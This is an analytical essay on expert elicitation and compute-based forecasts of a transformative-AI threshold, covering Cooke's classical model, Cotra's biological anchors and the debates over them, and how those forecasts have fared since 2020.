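Analysts often convert an expert's range to a different confidence level by scaling it in proportion to the confidence wanted. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10^31 FLOP, with 60% confidence that the true value lies between 10^27 and 10^35. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 1.5 (90/60). This gives 10^25 to 10^37 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale the lower limit becomes a negative number of FLOP.

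### How well the protocols do on questions with known answers

No experiment shows which protocol is most accurate. Such an experiment would have to assign many real experts to protocols at random and then wait until the correct answers were known, and O'Hagan notes that people have considered this impractical. The best evidence is about one part of one protocol, the weights in Cooke's model.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, review 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They calculated performance weights from about 80% of the seed questions in each study, scored the weighted combination on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two were equally good, the chance of at least 42 wins would be about one in five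 million.

That contest scored each method by calibration times information, the same product that determines the weights. On calibration alone, equal weights did better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won because they produced narrower distributions. Giving up some calibration for narrower distributions is good for many purposes, but less so for a government that mainly wants to know how likely T is to be surprisingly low.

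The weights also did little for point estimates. When Cooke and colleagues simply averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with the performance-weighted distribution and 1.46 times as large as with the equally weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions. Switching from performance weights to equal weights raised the error by only about 13%.

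Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one seed at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Using the same approach, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40. Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out single seeds is biased against performance weights. When they left out more seeds at a time, performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies.

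Experts do seem to differ in skill. In each of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the panel's members a thousand times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the studies, compared with the two or three expected if the differences between experts were only luck.

But ten or so seeds are too few to measure that skill precisely. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seeds, eight experts received weight in at least one split, and the weights of seven of them ranged from zero to 100% depending on which seeds the analysts used. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

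Seed questions can also have correlated answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that a single shared anomaly can then give a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score. This would be a serious problem with seeds about AI. If progress is unusually fast one year, most benchmark scores will be higher than expected, and an expert who was wrong only about the pace will miss on many questions at once.

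There is less evidence for the other protocols. Soares and colleagues list the lack of an explicit validation step as a weakness of SHELF, Delphi and IDEA, though organisers can add seed questions to IDEA. Part of the case for IDEA is the wording of its questions, which its developers say reduces overconfidence.

### Seeds for a threshold nobody has crossed

Cooke's model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will do well on the quantity of interest. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend seeds from the same subject whose answers will become known soon after the elicitation. If there are none, they accept unpublished past data or, as a last resort, past data from a neighbouring subject. In one of their examples, analysts wanted to know how a parasite would affect a species of oyster in which nobody had studied it. Their seed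 questions were about the same parasite in another species of oyster and a related parasite in the same species.

The closest seed questions for T would be about lesser thresholds, such as the training compute of the first system to pass some exam. But analysts know the answers only because a system has already passed, so every answer is at or below the largest training run so far, about 5×10^26 FLOP. Questions about the coming year might extend this by an order of magnitude. None of these seeds can show whether an expert is right to give T a 50% chance of exceeding 10^33 FLOP. Worse, an expert who places every threshold low could do well on the seeds and receive most of the weight.

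Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Cooke and colleagues also accept that their results might not extend to the quantities of interest if experts' performance depends on something particular to the seed questions.

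Elicitation may add nothing if experts know too little. Soares and colleagues give the example of infection rates for a new virus, where experts may not have seen enough to narrow the range. When experts know this little, a panel's answers will mostly reflect the anchors and the layout of the questions.

### Breaking the threshold into parts

Defenders of elicitation can reply that experts need not judge T directly. O'Hagan recommends rewriting a hard quantity in terms of easier ones, which he calls elaboration. The organisers of the 2014 workshop needed to estimate the number of long-term illnesses among people over 85 in 2035. They expressed it as the 2012 rate multiplied by the change in that rate and by the size of the population in 2035. Good data existed for the first and last factors, so the experts had to judge only the change.

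An AI threshold can be split up in a similar way, and some parts can have their own seed questions. For example, experts could estimate how often AI systems complete each stage of a cyberattack, and evaluators could then measure the actual rates.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how such an estimate can go wrong. They multiply success rates of 50% to 90% for seven stages of an attack on a company's network and get an 8.4% chance of completing the whole attack. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack of this kind in 6 of 10 attempts, about seven times the estimated rate.

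Some of the gap arises because the estimates and the simulation cover different conditions. The stage estimates come from a study of ransomware, a different kind of attack, and the simulation gave the model a fixed way into the network. The measured rate is based on only ten attempts, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, 26%, is three times the product of the estimates. Small errors compound quickly when estimates are multiplied. The seven estimates average 70%, and an average of 93% would have matched the measured rate. Anterola and colleagues leave the gap as an open question and use the measured figure for their main results.

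Splitting also requires a judgement about how the parts are related. Suppose T is the product of two factors, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The standard deviation of T is then 4.2 orders of magnitude if the factors are independent and 6 if they rise and fall together. O'Hagan says there is almost no research on how to ask experts about such links, and the two studies that Hanea and Nane cite suggest that the experts who give the best percentiles may not be the best at judging these links.

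The approach is still worth using, because people found the gap in the cyberattack estimate only when they could compare the estimate with a measurement. But splitting up the capability needed for takeover will leave at least one step that nobody can safely test, such as whether people would notice and stop the system in time.

### Elicitation for AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Most recent elicitations for AI risk models concern cyberattacks, where experts have relevant experience. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a study that used IDEA to turn test results into probabilities. Experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would succeed in developing and using malware. Repeating this with harder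 tasks gave a curve relating test scores to risk. Such a curve can become outdated quickly. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as an indicator because models were solving about 93% of it.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put nine cybersecurity experts through two rounds of IDEA. Their model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten uncertain factors that depend on how capable the AI is. Each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of capability, which meant 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. According to Anterola and colleagues, the ransomware scenario was the only one of the study's nine that human experts assessed.

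*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which concerns limits that companies set for their own models, is unusually clear about where its numbers come from. An appendix table separates figures with an outside source from the authors' own priors, which still need elicitation or better data. The outside figure is the worldwide cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors chose most of the rest, including how much of the danger remains if a company restricts access to customers it has vetted.

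This separation shows which conclusions depend on guesses. The authors estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Even if that estimate were sixty times too high, the harm would still exceed their reference level of $1 billion. They estimate $0.32 billion if only checked customers have access. If their guesses about how well the checks work were too optimistic by a factor of a little over three, that harm would exceed the reference level too. They give no figure for biological weapons, and they list expert estimates for each stage of an attack as a key missing input.

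The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts in that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

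These figures are hard to interpret. A loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic, and so do more than a million deaths, though the financial threshold is much easier to reach. Offering five categories may also have raised the experts' estimates. Spreading 100 points evenly over five levels puts 20 on catastrophe, so an expert who believed the probability was 2% but moved halfway towards an even spread would answer 11%. Saeri and colleagues did not test for this effect, but an experiment could do so by giving some experts a single category for all the milder outcomes.

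Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no track record as forecasters and that several of the risks have no past frequencies to calibrate against. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 17% to 26%, reflects how much the experts' answers varied, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

Expert time is also scarce. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that elicitation is expensive and that few people understand both AI development and the area at risk. Some wanted to find out whether language models could replace human panels, but others pointed to the lack of evidence that this works. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a Delphi panel of language models to estimate the probabilities in a developer's argument that its system is safe, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026)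 develops a way to evaluate such panels.

Language models could answer thousands of seed questions, which would measure their calibration far more precisely than ten seeds can. The questions would have to be about events after the models' training, since a model may have read the answers to older ones.

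## The biological anchors forecast and the argument over its bounds

The most detailed attempt to place an AI threshold between anchors is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, by a single researcher (Cotra, 2020). It estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model, meaning one that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. The report grew out of discussions between Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. The estimate assumes the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and a few years of effort to apply them, which gives it the reference date that any FLOP estimate needs.

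### From brains to FLOP

According to Epoch AI's guide to the method, Cotra treats the brain as a proof of concept. Some process "trained" the brain, so a similar amount of computation might train a machine. Cotra uses six anchors because it is unclear whether that process was one childhood or the whole of evolution, which differ by 17 orders of magnitude in computation.

The lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, for a total of about 10^24 FLOP. She then raises the median "somewhat arbitrarily" by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27, partly because AI models learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and still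 could not do most jobs that consist of reading and writing.

The highest anchor is evolution. Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumes that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10^4 FLOP per second. The product is 10^41 FLOP, though later accounts often give 10^43, as did most people in the debate described below. The estimate covers only the computation in nervous systems. A simulation would also need an environment, which could add many orders of magnitude.

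Three anchors start from the size of the brain instead of its history. Cotra assumes a model that performs 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain. If it resembled the networks of 2020, it would have about 3×10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Then

training FLOP = F × H × N,

where F is the computation per second of experience, H is the "effective horizon" and N is the number of horizons the model has to experience, which grows with the number of parameters. The effective horizon is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. When a model predicts the next word, this takes about a second. If it has to learn new skills as quickly as a person does, it could take years, because evolution selected for that ability over whole generations.

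Cotra considers any horizon from one second to 32 years plausible and calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She splits the range into three parts, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and puts a log-uniform prior on each. The resulting medians are about 10^31, 3×10^34 and 10^38 FLOP. Some later summaries give a slightly narrower range.

The sixth anchor also assumes a long horizon but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million. This lowers the median to 3×10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubts that researchers could design such a compact model soon, since each parameter would have to do millions of times more work than in an ordinary network.

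### Weights and dates

Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduces the probability of values that seem too low. The training run for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, used about 10^23 FLOP and did not transform the economy, so she gives lower values a probability of zero. She also discounts values between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller discounts for higher values, reasoning that companies would already have paid for such a run if it promised enormous profits. These changes remove about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, raising its median to 10^28, and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's distribution. An anchor that loses probability this way should also get less weight, because it predicted something that did not happen.

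| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she judged it to be. The final distribution is the weighted average of the anchors' separate distributions.

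*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports that David Roodman, who reviewed a draft, mainly criticised its "ecumenical" approach. An alternative to a mixture is to treat the anchors as separate measurements of the same number. Suppose two anchors give bell curves centred on 10^31 and 10^38, each with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. Both methods put the middle at 10^34.5, but an equally weighted mixture gives T a 12% chance of being below 10^28, while combining the curves as measurements gives 1%. The mixture seems right because the anchors are rival ideas about what determines T, so learning that evolution used 10^41 FLOP does not confirm an estimate based on the size of a network.

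Cotra dates transformative AI by estimating when somebody could afford the required computation. That date gets closer as algorithms improve, computation gets cheaper and companies become willing to spend more. The improvement from algorithms differs by anchor. For the evolution anchor, it halves the required computation every two years until the requirement has fallen by about five orders of magnitude, to 10^36 FLOP. Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

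### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the method in an imaginary dialogue with several forecasters who had used biology to predict AI. One was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had predicted human-level AI for around 2010 to 2020, based on when he expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power. He was nearly right about the hardware, but human-level AI did not follow.

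Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no evidence of the amount the other needs. He compares this to electric power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He objects to the evolution estimate for the same reason, since evolution produced brains without foresight, while people invent designs and understand why they work. In his view, even a perfect count of the computation that evolution used is "just not a relevant fact".

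He also rejects the idea that the anchors at least give a soft upper bound. They could do so only if an available method worked, and he thought the methods of the time probably wouldn't. He expected a brain-sized version of GPT-3 to stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, but later models have passed that level. Someone who shares his doubt can accept every number in Cotra's table and still learn nothing from it about when AI will arrive, because the first successful design may not have the properties that the table measures.

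Yudkowsky also objects to how a long report affects its readers. Cotra's contains many caveats and alternative calculations, which he thinks give the numbers more authority. He argues that so much uncertainty was a reason to throw the calculation out. A model with many adjustable inputs can produce whatever date feels reasonable. He adds that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about thirty years away, whenever they are writing, and that the 2020 report's median near 2050 fits this pattern suspiciously well.

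The complaint about the forecast's authority would apply even if brains and machines were alike. Because of the anchoring effect, readers who see a date such as 2052 can shift their own estimates toward it, even if they accept every caveat. But a date that looks arbitrary may still be right, and a forecaster who discards the calculation needs another way to choose a date, usually one that shows less of the reasoning.

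### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, answered that the method estimates when one brute-force route to AI would become affordable, and does not assume that AI will come from the techniques of 2020. By that date somebody may have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the date works as a soft upper bound. Karnofsky says he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful, because he uses it to bound the answer rather than pinpoint it.

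On this reading, differences between brains and machines matter less. The bound from evolution assumes only that people can use computation at least as well as natural selection did, and Karnofsky thinks there is good reason to believe this. He would even take an argument based on power consumption seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities when it used as much power as an insect. He thinks AI performance is related to computation in this way.

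He also thinks Moravec did well. In 1988 most people would have said that human-level AI was nowhere near. If it arrives in 2060, his own median at the time, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 will have been much better than that. Anyone with an earlier median, like Yudkowsky, should be even more impressed. This counters the claim that forecasting from biology always fails, but one roughly right date is little evidence that Moravec's reasoning was sound.

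The reply succeeds in defending the anchors as bounds but is less successful in defending the dates, because a 50% chance by 2052 comes from a full distribution over T, which a bound does not supply. Cotra expected the model to overstate the probability in the near term, when data or testing could delay projects, and to understate it in the long term, when a different route becomes more likely. She treated the result as a rough central estimate because these errors work in opposite directions. Readers could easily miss the difference between a bound and a central estimate, especially since Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* had introduced this and related reports as "focused almost entirely on forecasting one number", the year in which transformative AI arrives.

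Karnofsky says the anchors are no argument against expecting AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, because an upper bound does not rule out an earlier date.

### The exchange over 10^33

The comments under Karnofsky's reply contain the most direct argument about whether two anchors justify a distribution between them. It began when a critic asked what anyone could conclude from 10^43 FLOP. Another commenter worked out that this is about a year's output of a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer that uses all the power of a star. The critic saw no use for a bound that nobody will reach before AI arrives.

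Another commenter replied with a thought experiment in which every country bans training runs more than ten times larger than today's, and then somebody proves that a run a hundred times larger than today's would produce human-level AI. Nobody will ever do that run, but the proof should still make people expect human-level AI sooner, because if a hundred times is enough, ten times may be enough after more research.

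The critic accepted this for small factors. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster, but a speedup of ten or twenty orders of magnitude almost always requires a different kind of algorithm. The amount of computation the old algorithm needed is then no guide to how much the new one needs. So the critic thought that nobody's forecast should change if evolution had needed 10^60 operations instead of 10^43.

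Someone who appears to be Christiano, one of the advisers behind Cotra's report, countered that if 40 orders of magnitude separate today from the upper limit instead of 20, a typical order of magnitude gets 2.5% instead of 5%, and that a factor of two is a large change. The critic asked whether he would really apply this to any algorithm, so that a known method needing Y times too much compute implies a 50% chance of one needing only √Y times too much. He said he would, because if 10^43 FLOP are enough and 10^23 are not, that alone is a reason to guess a 50% chance that 10^33 are enough. He extended the rule to numbers in general, including the mass of a random object in the universe.

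He made an exception for gaps as enormous as the one between 2^(2^10) and 2^(2^100), where he would spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm. He would put the median there near 2^(2^50), whereas the log-uniform prior puts it near 2^(2^99). He thus concedes that the two anchors alone do not determine the scale. The choice makes little difference in the AI case, where the anchors are 10^23 and 10^43 and a double logarithm moves the median only from 10^33 to about 10^31.4.

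The critic then asked whether four more orders of magnitude of computation would give a method derived from brute-force evolution a 20% chance of producing AGI. That would be absurd, since brute-force evolution achieves nothing at that scale. Scaled-up neural networks had a real chance, but they might also level off and never reach AGI, and the amount of computation evolution used doesn't limit how much they would need.

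The objection wrongly equates T with the compute that one method needs. T depends on whichever method needs the least compute, and the 20% covers all methods, known and unknown. Christiano apparently gave a similar reply, saying that he had never mentioned methods derived from evolution and that 20% was a fair first guess for AGI from this consideration alone. He didn't think anyone should stop there, but he thought 20% was still better than most communities' estimates.

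But the critic was right that evidence about a particular method can make the upper anchor much less important. Suppose a forecaster gives neural networks a 40% chance of reaching the threshold somewhere in the eight orders of magnitude above 10^27 FLOP, with each order of magnitude equally likely. For the other 60%, the forecaster knows only the bound from evolution and uses the log-uniform prior.

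| Chance that T lies between 10^27 and 10^31 | Upper anchor of 10^43 | Upper anchor of 10^60 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform prior alone | 25% | 12% |
| With a 40% chance that neural networks suffice | 35% | 27% |

Moving the upper anchor by 17 orders of magnitude halves the first estimate but lowers the second by less than a quarter. Forecasters already knew a good deal about neural networks by 2020, and Cotra put most of the weight in her mixture on them.

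### What algorithms show

Both sides appealed to experience with algorithms. The critic said that counterexamples were easy to find. The defender said that savings such as 10^40 to 10^30 are routine, and that one algorithm's running time is often a useful guide to a very different algorithm's. Neither worked through an example, though computer science has many.

The determinant of a 35-by-35 table of numbers is a sum of about 10^40 products, some added and some subtracted. Calculating every product would take at least 10^40 steps, but Gaussian elimination, a method taught in introductory linear algebra courses, finds the determinant in about 14,000. The permanent of the same table is the same sum with every product added. Gaussian elimination doesn't work for the permanent, and a standard method that does, Ryser's formula, takes about 10^12 steps.

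The lower anchor for both problems is about 10^3 steps, the time needed to read the table. A forecaster who knew only the anchors would give both the same log-uniform prior, with a median around 10^21.5 steps.

| Problem | Lower anchor | Obvious method | Better method | Prior probability at or below the better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant, 35 rows | 10^3 | 10^40 | 10^4 | 3% |
| Permanent, 35 rows | 10^3 | 10^40 | 10^12 | 24% |
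| Multiplying two tables with 10^10 rows | 10^20 | 10^30 | 10^23.8 | 38% |
| Finding an entry in an unsorted list | 10^3 | 10^40 | none | 100% |

The third row omits constant factors and is based on the best method known in 1990. In the last row, an ordinary computer can learn about an entry only by looking at it, so in the worst case it must check all 10^40 entries.

These examples support parts of both arguments. The best method never needs more computation than the obvious one, so the obvious method does set an upper bound. But the determinant and the permanent have the same anchors, and the computation they need differs by eight orders of magnitude. The critic is right that the anchors leave out the most important factor, which is whether the problem has structure that a clever method can use. It doesn't follow that someone who knows nothing about that structure should ignore the bound.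 Spreading probability evenly between the anchors would be reasonable if problems of unknown structure had solutions scattered across the range.

Four examples are too few to show whether they do, and textbooks tend to include problems for which somebody found a shortcut. Computer scientists could test the rule by listing a few hundred problems without looking at the answers, recording the computation required by the first known method and a simple lower limit for each, and counting how often the best method falls in each tenth of the logarithmic range. If the results clustered at the two ends, the log-uniform prior would be a poor first guess for algorithms.

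There is some reason to expect that developing AI will take less computation than evolution did. In evolution, the feedback on a genome is whether its owner survives and reproduces. When engineers train a neural network, they calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the result, so each example provides far more information. This makes the problem more like the determinant than the unsorted list, and favors the lower half of the range. However, this argument relies on knowledge about AI beyond the anchors themselves.

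### Kokotajlo's even spread

Kokotajlo used the log-uniform prior to criticise Cotra from the opposite direction to most skeptics. He treated the 10^41 FLOP estimated for evolution as a loose upper bound and spread 85% of his probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between there and the training runs of the time. That gives about 5% to each order of magnitude, and about 25% to the region of the lifetime anchor. He found it perplexing that Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 5%, even after raising its median a thousandfold to allow for what evolution has built into a newborn brain.

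The two figures measure slightly different things. His 25% is the probability of a range about five orders of magnitude wide, while her 5% is the weight of one hypothesis. Her other hypotheses also put some probability in that range, which narrows the gap but does not close it. For example, if a quarter of the short-horizon distribution lies below 10^29 FLOP, that adds five percentage points to her 5%.

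Cotra's discount for low values also explains little of the difference. Applying the same discount to Kokotajlo's even spread between 10^24 and 10^41 lowers the probability of a value below 10^29 only from 25% to about 21%. The rest has to come from her other reasons for doubting the lifetime anchor. For that anchor to be right, a model would have to be much smaller than the brain or learn from far less data than the trends of 2020 suggested, and she considered both unlikely. She also thought that if so little computation were enough, investors would already value AI companies much more highly.

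These are legitimate reasons to depart from an even spread, though the argument from investors is weak. Nobody had yet tried a run of 10^26 FLOP, and investors could have known as little about T as everyone else.

The even spread has a median of 10^34 FLOP. Lining up the medians in Cotra's table puts the middle of her mixture at about 10^34 or 10^35, so six anchors and a long investigation barely moved the central estimate. They mainly shifted probability from low values to the middle. The low values mattered most for anyone preparing for AI within a decade or two, and the probability Cotra gave them depended on her judgement of how efficiently machines could learn.

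## How anchor-based AI forecasts have fared since 2020

Cotra's forecast combined a probability distribution over the FLOP that transformative AI requires with a schedule for when somebody could afford that much compute. Nobody can check the distribution yet, but AI developers are far ahead of the schedule, based on six years of data.

### Effective compute grew three times faster than expected

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compares Epoch AI's measurements with the inputs to Davidson's 2023 model. That model extends Cotra's method by letting AI systems speed up AI research. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, which happens to equal the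 total they expected, and better algorithms contributed another factor of three.

Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. They made a small mistake by leaving out the growing length of training runs, and a large one by expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was 200%. The algorithm error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in their forecasts, measured in orders of magnitude.

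Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the best-known model of 2012. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, a gain of roughly 70% a year. Cotra used this as one of her "anchoring points" but chose a slower rate, because researchers can't work directly on transformative AI as they can on a narrow benchmark. Alexander thinks the benchmark misled her because matching a 2012 model was an easy task, while work at the frontier of AI is hard. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.

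The largest error came from an anchor for the growth rate, not from one for T. Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction, but 70% would also have been far too low. She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 when given Epoch AI's numbers, and he concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. But in Crox's calculation, faster growth alone moves full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Both changes together, with some allowance for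 growth slowing down, give a date around 2030, so about half of the correction came from the new estimate of the compute requirement.

### The same prior with two growth rates

Keeping the prior fixed shows how much the forecast depends on the growth rate. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 used the log-uniform prior between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP and started from GPT-3, which took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it increases by a factor of about 2,200, or 3.3 orders of magnitude, by 2026, and the prior gives a 17% chance that developers reach T by then. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it increases by a factor of 1.5 million, or 6.2 orders of magnitude, and the chance is 31%.

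Both calculations use the same prior, so the whole difference comes from the rate. To get 31% with the slower rate, the forecaster would have had to lower the upper anchor from 10^43 to about 10^34. The debate about how much computation evolution used was about a less important input, since choosing 10^41 instead of 10^43 only changes the 31% to 34%.

The table shows how long it would take to reach the median of each of Cotra's anchors if growth stayed constant.

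| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 9 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 14 | 8 |
| Log-uniform prior, for comparison | 10^33 | 18 | 10 |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 19 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 21 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 32 | 17 |

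Cotra expected growth to slow, which is one reason her median date was as late as 2052. By 2026 developers had as much effective compute as 3.6-fold growth would have given them in 2031. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031.

This test shows that the rate was wrong, but it doesn't confirm the prior, because a forecaster who gives 31% shouldn't be surprised whether or not developers have reached T.

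### Single numbers for uncertain inputs

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra's treatment of the rate a few years earlier. Alexander quotes his complaint that the model was overconfident because inputs such as algorithmic efficiency were "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". Hobbhahn also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but his best guess, that efficiency would double every 1.3 to 1.6 years, was still much slower than the threefold annual gain that Epoch AI measured.

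How much a distribution over the rate would have helped depends on the prior over T. With the log-uniform prior, the chance of reaching T within n years is

n × log₁₀(g) / 20,

where g is the yearly growth in effective compute. This is proportional to the logarithm of g. If the forecaster replaces 3.6 with equal chances of 10.7 and 1.2, which are equally far from it on a logarithmic scale, the chance of reaching T by 2026 is still 17%.

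The same change matters much more with a bell curve. Suppose the curve has a median of 10^34.5 FLOP, close to the middle of Cotra's mixture, and a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold then gives a 2% chance of reaching T by 2026, while equal chances of 10.7-fold and 1.2-fold growth give 5%. The chance rises because fast growth would bring developers to a range where the curve assigns much more probability, while slow growth could lower the chance by at most the original 2 percentage points. Hobbhahn's criticism was therefore right about a forecast like Cotra's, where fixing the growth rate at a single number hides much of the chance of early AI. Alexander adds that a formal analysis with distributions might have shown her which input deserved more research.

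### Method or luck

Alexander also finds that the choice of anchors made little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and using only the middle anchor, a brain-sized network with a medium horizon, barely changes the estimates. He finds it hard to tell whether the method worked as intended, by averaging several guesses and landing near the truth, or Cotra was lucky.

The cancellation is weak evidence for the method. Cotra gave the middle anchor the largest weight and put others on both sides of it, so the average was likely to fall near the middle even if the other anchors had little merit. The log-uniform prior uses no information about the size of the brain, yet 10.7-fold growth reaches its median after ten years, compared with eleven for the middle anchor. If AGI arrives around 2030, a forecaster with two rough anchors and the right growth rate would have done about as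 well as one who had studied the brain in detail.

Earlier forecasts based on the brain's computing power are also inconclusive. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used this method in about 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which now looks better than Cotra's much more careful estimate. But Moravec used the same method to predict 2010 and later 2040. Because the method can give dates thirty years apart, it would deserve little credit if one of them turned out to be close.

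The anchors also matter more for early dates than for the median. Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors account for much of the probability she gave to values below 10^29 FLOP, and a forecaster who kept only the middle anchor would lose most of that probability.

Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are moving on to tasks that take hours. But Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, not how long a task takes a person. Developers train language models largely on next-word prediction, which has a very short horizon, and these models can do work that takes people hours. If anything, that supports the short-horizon anchor, although later stages of training use longer horizons. The anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP is also almost 100 times the level that 10.7-fold growth had reached by 2026.

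Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He expected a new paradigm to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, but Alexander sees no such shift up to early 2026. The biggest change came around 2024, when models became able to improve their answers by computing for longer before responding, and Alexander considers it too small to count. Yudkowsky does look closer to the truth than Cotra on the date, because he argued that AI would come before 2050 since people would look for a faster route if the existing one was slow.

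### What can be scored before anyone crosses the threshold

A prior over T, the date when developers cross the threshold, can be fully scored only once people agree that they have crossed it. Transformative AI is easier to judge, because a tenfold increase in the world economy's growth rate would be visible, and it has not happened. "AGI" is vaguer, and people may disagree for years about whether a given system qualifies.

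Even an undisputed crossing would provide only one observation. Suppose T turns out to be 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. The log-uniform prior assigns 5% to the order of magnitude around that value, and the bell curve used above assigns about the same. The crossing would be strong evidence against an even spread over a linear scale, but it would not help in choosing between the log-uniform prior and the bell curve.

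Until then, forecasters can score a prior on the values developers have ruled out. Each stronger model that falls short raises the lower anchor and counts against priors that made success by that point likely. With 10.7-fold growth, the lower anchor in 2026 is about 10^29 FLOP using 2020 methods. The log-uniform prior gave a 69% chance that T exceeded this, and Cotra's mixture gave roughly 90%. The failures so far therefore favor her mixture by odds of about 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

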